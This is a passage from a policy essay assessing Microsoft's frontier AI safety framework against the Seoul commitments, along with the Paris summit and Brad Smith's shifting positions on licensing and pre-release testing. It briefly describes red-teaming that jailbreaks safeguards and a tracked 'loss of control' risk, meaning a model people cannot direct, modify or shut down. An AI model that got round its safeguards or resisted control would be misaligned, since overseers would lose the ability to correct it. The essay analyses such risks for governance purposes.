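Staff then rate the model again. If they rate it medium, they send the executive officers a recommendation arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers approve or refuse. If the model still rates high, staff add more safeguards, and if none lowers the rating, Microsoft pauses.

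The second rating is the weakest step. Microsoft defines medium as the ability to automate parts of low-level phishing and similar attacks. But a model trained to refuse usually still has the dangerous ability, and anyone who gets around the refusal can use it. In practice, a medium rating after safeguards means that the testers could not get at that ability, which depends on how hard they tried. Microsoft gives no maximum acceptable success rate for attacks on the safeguards. This problem exists across the industry, since Stelling and colleagues gave none of the twelve companies they assessed more than 10% for measurable limits of this kind.

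The imaginary model can also be compared with a real one, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft released in July 2026 to help security teams find and repair software flaws. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), its red team first tested the model on a network cut off from the internet for abilities such as writing malware and developing complete exploits. An automated system then attacked the safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Microsoft's security experts also tested the model by hand, and an independent reviewer found no critical-severity problems. Only approved customers of one Microsoft security product can use the model. This is consistent with *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), in which Microsoft says it applies some of its most rigorous measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

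The model scored zero on all three parts of a benchmark for generating exploits, so on its own it is probably well short of a high rating. But the card does not include a rating, although Microsoft had promised to publish each model's risk classification. The model may have fallen outside the framework because it is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, but the card does not make clear whether it did.

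### Checking the promises

The table compares the 2025 framework with the eight Seoul clauses. Seven of the verdicts cover only what Microsoft wrote in the framework. The verdict on clause VII also covers what the company has since published about its models.

| Seoul promise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Partly met | Microsoft screens models from pre-training onwards, but a model that only matches the frontier can miss the full assessment. |
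| II. Set thresholds | Partly met | Three abilities have four levels each. Microsoft barely explains how it chose them and mentions no advice from its home government. |
| III. Describe safeguards | Met | Microsoft lists security and safety measures, though those for critical models are provisional. |
| IV. Stop if safeguards fail | Met | Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment. |
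| V. Keep investing | Met | Microsoft promises further research and work with other companies, but gives no amounts. |
| VI. Be accountable | Partly met | Executive officers decide, with internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft does not describe the resources. |
| VII. Be transparent | Partly met | Microsoft published the framework on time, but its cards for two of its own models in 2026 lack risk ratings. |
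| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Partly met | Outside experts may help to test models. A role in checking whether Microsoft follows the framework is missing. |

Clause II matters most, because the promise to stop depends on it. Microsoft's thresholds are a real advance on 2023. An outsider can now see, for instance, that Microsoft would not knowingly release a model that still gave a science graduate meaningful help with a known biological weapon. But Microsoft does not define "meaningful", so two people with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Yet the Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds have been breached.

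On clause VIII, Microsoft's practice seems better than its wording. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that over the previous year it worked with ten firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But these outsiders test models, which is a different job from auditing Microsoft and reporting any step it skipped.

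A larger limitation is that Microsoft wrote the framework for models it builds itself, so the limits applied mainly to models it had yet to make. The framework does not mention OpenAI, whose models Microsoft was selling, or the Deployment Safety Board.

### A score of 18%

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. Other members of the team reviewed every initial score.

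Microsoft scored 18%, the median. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately high, since mature industries have had decades to develop their methods. But the researchers calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks, so the high standard only partly explains the low scores.

Microsoft did best on treating risks (28%) and on governance (25%). It was the only company that clearly designated who owned the risks, and it scored highest for internal audit and for describing its governance structure. It scored 13% for analysing and evaluating risks and did worst on identifying them, where its 7% was the joint lowest score. Like nearly all the other companies, it had no process for discovering dangers not already on its list.

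Microsoft's score for its policy on halting work looks harsh. It received no more than 25%, while xAI received 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in certain circumstances. Microsoft wrote that it "will" pause, which is a firmer promise. Its weakness is that Microsoft alone decides when a risk cannot be sufficiently mitigated.

Like the earlier reviewers, Stelling and colleagues judged documents rather than practice. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was any good. Their main conclusion depends little on the exact scores. They think current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account, because vague wording makes it hard to predict what the company will do or to show afterwards that it broke its word. Microsoft's framework fits this description well. It gives staff a sensible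 order of work, but an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

### The 2026 revision and the promise to pause

Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, as it was beginning to build its own large models. The most prominent is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. In its technical report, Microsoft (2026) says it trained the model from scratch, without learning from another company's model, and ranks it among the strongest of similar size, which is a more modest claim than calling it a frontier model. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations and does not itself give a risk rating.

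Microsoft has not weakened its promise to pause. The sentence in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is unchanged from 2025. By contrast, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, its rivals Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The index does not grade Microsoft, so the comparison is based on Microsoft's own text.

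Competitors can still affect when the promise applies. Microsoft rates a model partly by how much it adds to what is already available, so if another company releases a dangerous model that anyone can download, a similar Microsoft model adds less and may receive a lower rating. This is defensible because withholding a model does little good if attackers already have an equivalent. But it also means Microsoft could release a more dangerous model than before without changing its promise.

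The revision also added two tracked abilities, loss of control (a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down) and harmful manipulation of people at scale. The first is the danger Smith had in mind when he asked for safety brakes. Microsoft has not yet set the thresholds that clause II asks for on either ability. It says only that it is researching how to test for them and what risk to accept.

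Microsoft also described a search for new risks through open-ended red teaming, research and incident monitoring, which addresses the area where it had scored 7%. It promised to publish material revisions within 30 days, and to let internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve outside testers.

Other changes loosened the text. Microsoft used to promise a new full assessment at least every six months, and now promises one only when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. It reviews the framework at least once a year instead of every six months. It also removed the definition of "frontier capabilities", the condition that sends a model to full assessment. Read literally, the old definition left out models that only matched the frontier. Removing it closed that gap, but Microsoft did not write a new definition, so it has more discretion than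 before.

Microsoft also changed which models it screens. It now screens models that fall under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, along with models it has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models. Microsoft could end up screening more models, but it no longer promises to screen a model simply because it expects that model to have frontier capabilities. If legislators narrow those laws, the framework will cover fewer models.

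Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the new schedule for full assessments. Microsoft may still repeat them every six months and have only stopped promising to, or perhaps no model had yet needed a second one. If neither is true, either its practice has changed or it was not following the first version.

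The exact wording of a promise matters more now than it did in Seoul, where breaking one carried no penalty. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer precise ones.

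## Paris, the change of emphasis and Smith's later judgement

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework just in time for the Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul promise. The hosts, however, were mostly concerned with other subjects. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page gave the summit's aim as more sustainable AI "working for collective progress and in the public interest".

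### Crampton's delegation

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, led the company's delegation, as she wrote the following week in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* (Crampton, 2025). No record has surfaced that Smith attended or spoke, though he may have gone without speaking in public. Fisayo-Bambi (2025) listed Microsoft among the companies expected in Paris. *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) named Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of Mistral as notable guests. None of Smith's posts on Microsoft's policy blog between September 2024 and July 2025 has a title about the summit. In his 2026 conversation with Rishi Sunak on Tools and Weapons, Smith recalled being at Bletchley and agreed that they had both been in India, but he did not say that he had been in Paris.

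Crampton described a much broader agenda than at earlier summits, covering the opportunities of AI, the future of work, culture, innovation and governance. She wrote about what should happen next, beginning with the scientific report that the Bletchley summit had set in motion. Yoshua Bengio's group had published the full *International AI Safety Report* shortly before the Paris summit. Crampton wanted more research on the gaps it identified, and a "tight feedback loop" between its authors, the AI safety institutes and companies applying frameworks like Microsoft's.

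Her second priority was common reporting. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, companies can voluntarily report what they do about each of the 11 actions in a code of conduct. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed up for the first round. Answering one set of questions for many governments saves companies work and makes their answers easier for outsiders to compare.

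The third was ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the summit with support from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. It would offer free, open-source safety tools to organisations of any size. Crampton said the start-ups she met were excited about it. Such tools could well help a small company that cannot afford a large safety team, but online safety is a different problem from testing whether a frontier model can help somebody build a weapon.

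All this work was voluntary. Crampton did not ask for licences or for testing before release, and she did not mention the summit's most public disagreement, which was over its declaration.

### Three summits compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Agenda | Risks of frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Adoption, investment, work, culture and governance |
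| Requests to companies | Publish safety policies and support government testing | Set thresholds and publish a safety framework by the next summit | Deliver the frameworks promised in Seoul and support voluntary projects such as ROOST |
| Who signed | 28 governments, including the United States and China; ten companies joined the testing statement | Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration; 16 companies made the safety commitments | 60 countries, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom |

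The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, but that summit also produced the most demanding promise of the series, which was to stop if a risk could not be reduced. Paris added no promise of that kind. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the change as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI, and said President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism.

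Macron also wanted money for French AI. On the first day he announced €109 billion of investment, much of it from private sources, according to Fortune (2025). Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the Paris start-up PRISM Eval, told the magazine that Europeans were good at research and not bad at innovating, but were "lacking the capitalistic firepower".

New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes the closing declaration as calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which made safety now one of seven listed qualities.

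The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The United States objected to the cautious approach to AI that it associated with these summits. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

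Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI was advancing too quickly for governments to give its security risks so little attention. This is a strong criticism of Paris as a successor to Bletchley. Leaders have few chances to agree on testing when they meet once a year, and they spent much of the Paris meeting on other subjects.

There is still a good case for the wider agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments have little to do at a summit devoted to testing frontier models. They do have to decide how to use AI in schools and hospitals, and whether they can afford the computing power. They are also more likely to support common safety rules if they expect to share in AI's benefits. These are reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but they do not justify the slowdown in work on frontier safety.

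### What Smith said in 2025

Smith's priorities had moved in much the same direction before Paris. His essay *The golden opportunity for American AI*, published by Microsoft on 3 January 2025, set out a programme of investment, AI skills training and exports for the incoming Trump administration. Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion that financial year on data centres for AI. Smith argued that China might repeat with AI what Huawei had done in telecommunications, when subsidised equipment spread through developing countries before Western rivals could respond. He concluded that the United States had to move first and avoid slowing its companies "with heavy-handed regulations".

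Smith did not mention licensing. He praised regulatory cooperation among democracies and hoped the new administration would build on AI diplomacy in the G7, so he was not against all international rules. But he presented them mainly as a way to make American products easier to trust and sell.

On 17 February, six days after the Paris summit closed, Smith appeared in Warsaw with the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, and announced another $700 million of investment. Microsoft's *The view from Warsaw* (2025), his post about the visit, covers trade, cybersecurity, skills and European competitiveness, but does not mention the Paris summit or frontier safety. Smith promised that Microsoft would adapt to European rules. He also wrote of keeping the company's "license to operate" in each country, meaning the trust of governments and local communities, whereas the licence he had asked for in 2023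 was a legal one.

The clearest evidence is Smith's written testimony for a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025. *Winning the AI race* asked for faster permits, half a million new electricians over ten years, more research funding and better access to public data. Smith wanted export controls to keep security standards for data centres but drop numerical limits on the chips that many friendly countries could buy. The testimony did not include licences for models, safety brakes or testing before release.

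Smith went further when he answered questions. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman called the idea disastrous, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Smith agreed and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. Axios (2025) summed up the companies' position as minimal regulation and maximum government support.

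That summary slightly oversimplifies Smith's position. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set AI standards, he said yes, while Altman said he didn't think it was necessary. Smith added that standards usually begin in industry before a government body adopts them. He also described how the Deployment Safety Board reviewed OpenAI's models and said Microsoft had a second board of its own for applications. But the standards were not tied to a licence, and the companies ran the reviews themselves.

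It is fair to say that by May Smith had dropped licensing, at least in Washington, although no formal retraction has surfaced. In January and February he had only left it out. In May he rejected its central feature, since a rule that a developer needs a licence to release a model is a pre-approval requirement. He said "including" at state level, so his warning covered federal approval as well, and he did not mention that he had once asked for it. Perhaps he would still have accepted a light national licence, as one could argue that Cruz had asked a loaded question and that Smith was worried about 50 states each inventing its own procedure.

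### "Go back to Bletchley Park"

A year later Smith was much closer to his old position. When he spoke to Sunak in May 2026, both had recently attended the summit in India, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. Sunak praised its attention to health care, education and agriculture, and said he was "relatively relaxed" that each summit had a different theme. He was more troubled by Paris, because he thought some people had used the security agenda to pursue other concerns about technology, and that these social questions had divided politicians who might have agreed on national security.

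Smith took up the point, arguing that governments and companies are trying to balance innovation against security, and that every topic they add makes it harder to hold a large group together. He thought this had contributed to what he called "almost" a pause in countries' ability to move forward together with the United States.

Smith's argument is only partly convincing as an explanation of the American refusal in Paris. By Smith's own account, Vance worried that regulation would slow innovation and so hurt the United States in its race with China. He could have had the same objection to a short declaration only about safety. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley, and the change of president probably mattered more than the length of the agenda. Smith's argument works better as practical advice. A summit can discuss farming and schools with all its participants, as India's did,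 but an agreement to test frontier models needs a precise text and support from the few countries where companies build them.

His second argument was about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws in software. Americans had decided against a law requiring companies to submit frontier models to the government, on the theory that not having one would speed up innovation. As a result, Smith said, Anthropic had perhaps the best model in the world and could not release it. The White House had persuaded the company to wait, and some sensible people had stopped to think. He said this might work "for the month of May", but he doubted that anyone could keep relying on companies' good nature and on one government catching each problem in time. He then asked Sunak whether "maybe we should go back to Bletchley Park a second time", and Sunak agreed.

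The conversation was comfortable, since Sunak advised both Microsoft and Anthropic, and he did not ask Smith about the Senate hearing. Smith spoke of Americans who had concluded that they wanted no such law, but did not mention that he had himself warned Congress against pre-approval. He could perhaps distinguish between submitting a model for testing and waiting for permission to release it, but he did not do so on either occasion.

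The Mythos case is also not evidence that rules would have led to a faster release, since a regulator might have held the model back for just as long. Under a law, though, Anthropic would have known beforehand which models it had to submit, who would judge them and on what grounds. Sunak made the same point when he said that nobody had yet written down whom the arrangement covered or who made the decisions.

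Events soon supported Smith's doubts about goodwill. In June the US government asked Anthropic to withdraw another model, Fable 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Smith said the company refused and the Commerce Department then used export-control law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market worldwide. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had published no standard for either case, though it had eased both restrictions by early July.

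Smith told her that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan without rules. He thought the government had been right to act on Fable, and that frontier models needed assessment before release. He complained that officials had only one legal tool, which was made for exports. He still did not want regulation to be "heavy-handed". In January 2025 he had used that phrase to argue for restraint, but now he also asked that government have "enough of a touch" to do the job.

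By October, Smith wanted more than voluntary pledges, which he considered a good step but no longer enough. In a BBC interview reported in Constantin's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (2026), he complained that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". He wanted an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, and a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. He said the most important measure was for government evaluators to sign off frontier models before release. On 13 October, the eve of another international AI summit, he told reporters in Dublin that companies and governments must "act with urgency" to create "real and effective safety standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*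 (2026).

The brake is almost unchanged from Smith's 2023 proposal. Mandatory sign-off would in effect be a licence to release a model, though the earlier plan was wider and would have licensed data centres too. Smith compared sign-off with the inspection of milk and the certification of aircraft, and said, "We know how to do this for other products." That is too confident, because a milk inspector knows which bacteria to look for and how many are too many, while Microsoft's own thresholds for frontier models are much vaguer.

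Smith wanted Britain to lead because he considered its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. He also thought it helped that Washington views London differently from Brussels. But a power to block releases would risk the trust Sunak had hoped to win by not making the institute a regulator. A legal duty to provide access could solve that problem, but it would change the arrangement Sunak made at Bletchley.

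### Microsoft's interest in one set of rules

Throughout these changes Smith wanted countries to coordinate their rules, and he still cited aviation as the example. He told Sunak that without coordination, a bank such as Barclays might end up with one model in Britain and another in the United States for a single workforce.

Common rules would benefit Microsoft by lowering its costs and making its investments safer. By May 2025 it was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries, and it cannot easily leave a country whose rules it dislikes. "These datacenters are not built on wheels," Smith wrote in his Warsaw post. A duty to put brakes into cloud infrastructure would also be easier for Microsoft to meet than for a small competitor.

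The argument still has merit. Few people can test a frontier model well, and ten governments that each run the same test will learn little more than one would alone. If they divided the work, one could specialise in testing for cyberattack risks and another in testing for biological weapons risks. A small country could also use results it could not produce itself.

But some of the repeated testing that annoys companies is useful. While testing methods are immature, a second team may find a danger that the first missed. Mutual recognition would also encourage developers to apply wherever the examiners were most lenient, unless every country enforced the same minimum. Governments could save much of the effort by sharing their results while keeping the power to refuse a model, but this would not give Microsoft the single approval it would like.

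Trust between governments is a harder problem. Sunak told Smith that European leaders welcomed Microsoft's written assurances, but that the company answers to a government in Washington whose behaviour it cannot guarantee. The Fable episode was an example a month later, when an American order cut off users abroad. Smith thought Europeans had misread the order, because it was meant to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. Even if he is right, any hospital outside the United States that depended on the model still lost it. Smith acknowledged to Nolan that foreign customers will not buy American services without confidence in "continuity of supply". Common safety rules would not provide that confidence unless they also limited what Washington could do on its own.

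Microsoft's interest in uniform rules does not explain why Smith changed his mind about approval before release, because the company had that interest throughout. His changes fit the political mood in Washington better. He asked for licences in 2023, when Congress was open to licensing, and warned against pre-approval in 2025, when Congress was hostile to it. In 2026 he wanted governments to sign off models, and after Mythos the administration itself began to hold models back. Smith could answer that Mythos was new evidence of danger and that he was right to respond to it. The politics and the evidence changed at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed his mind.
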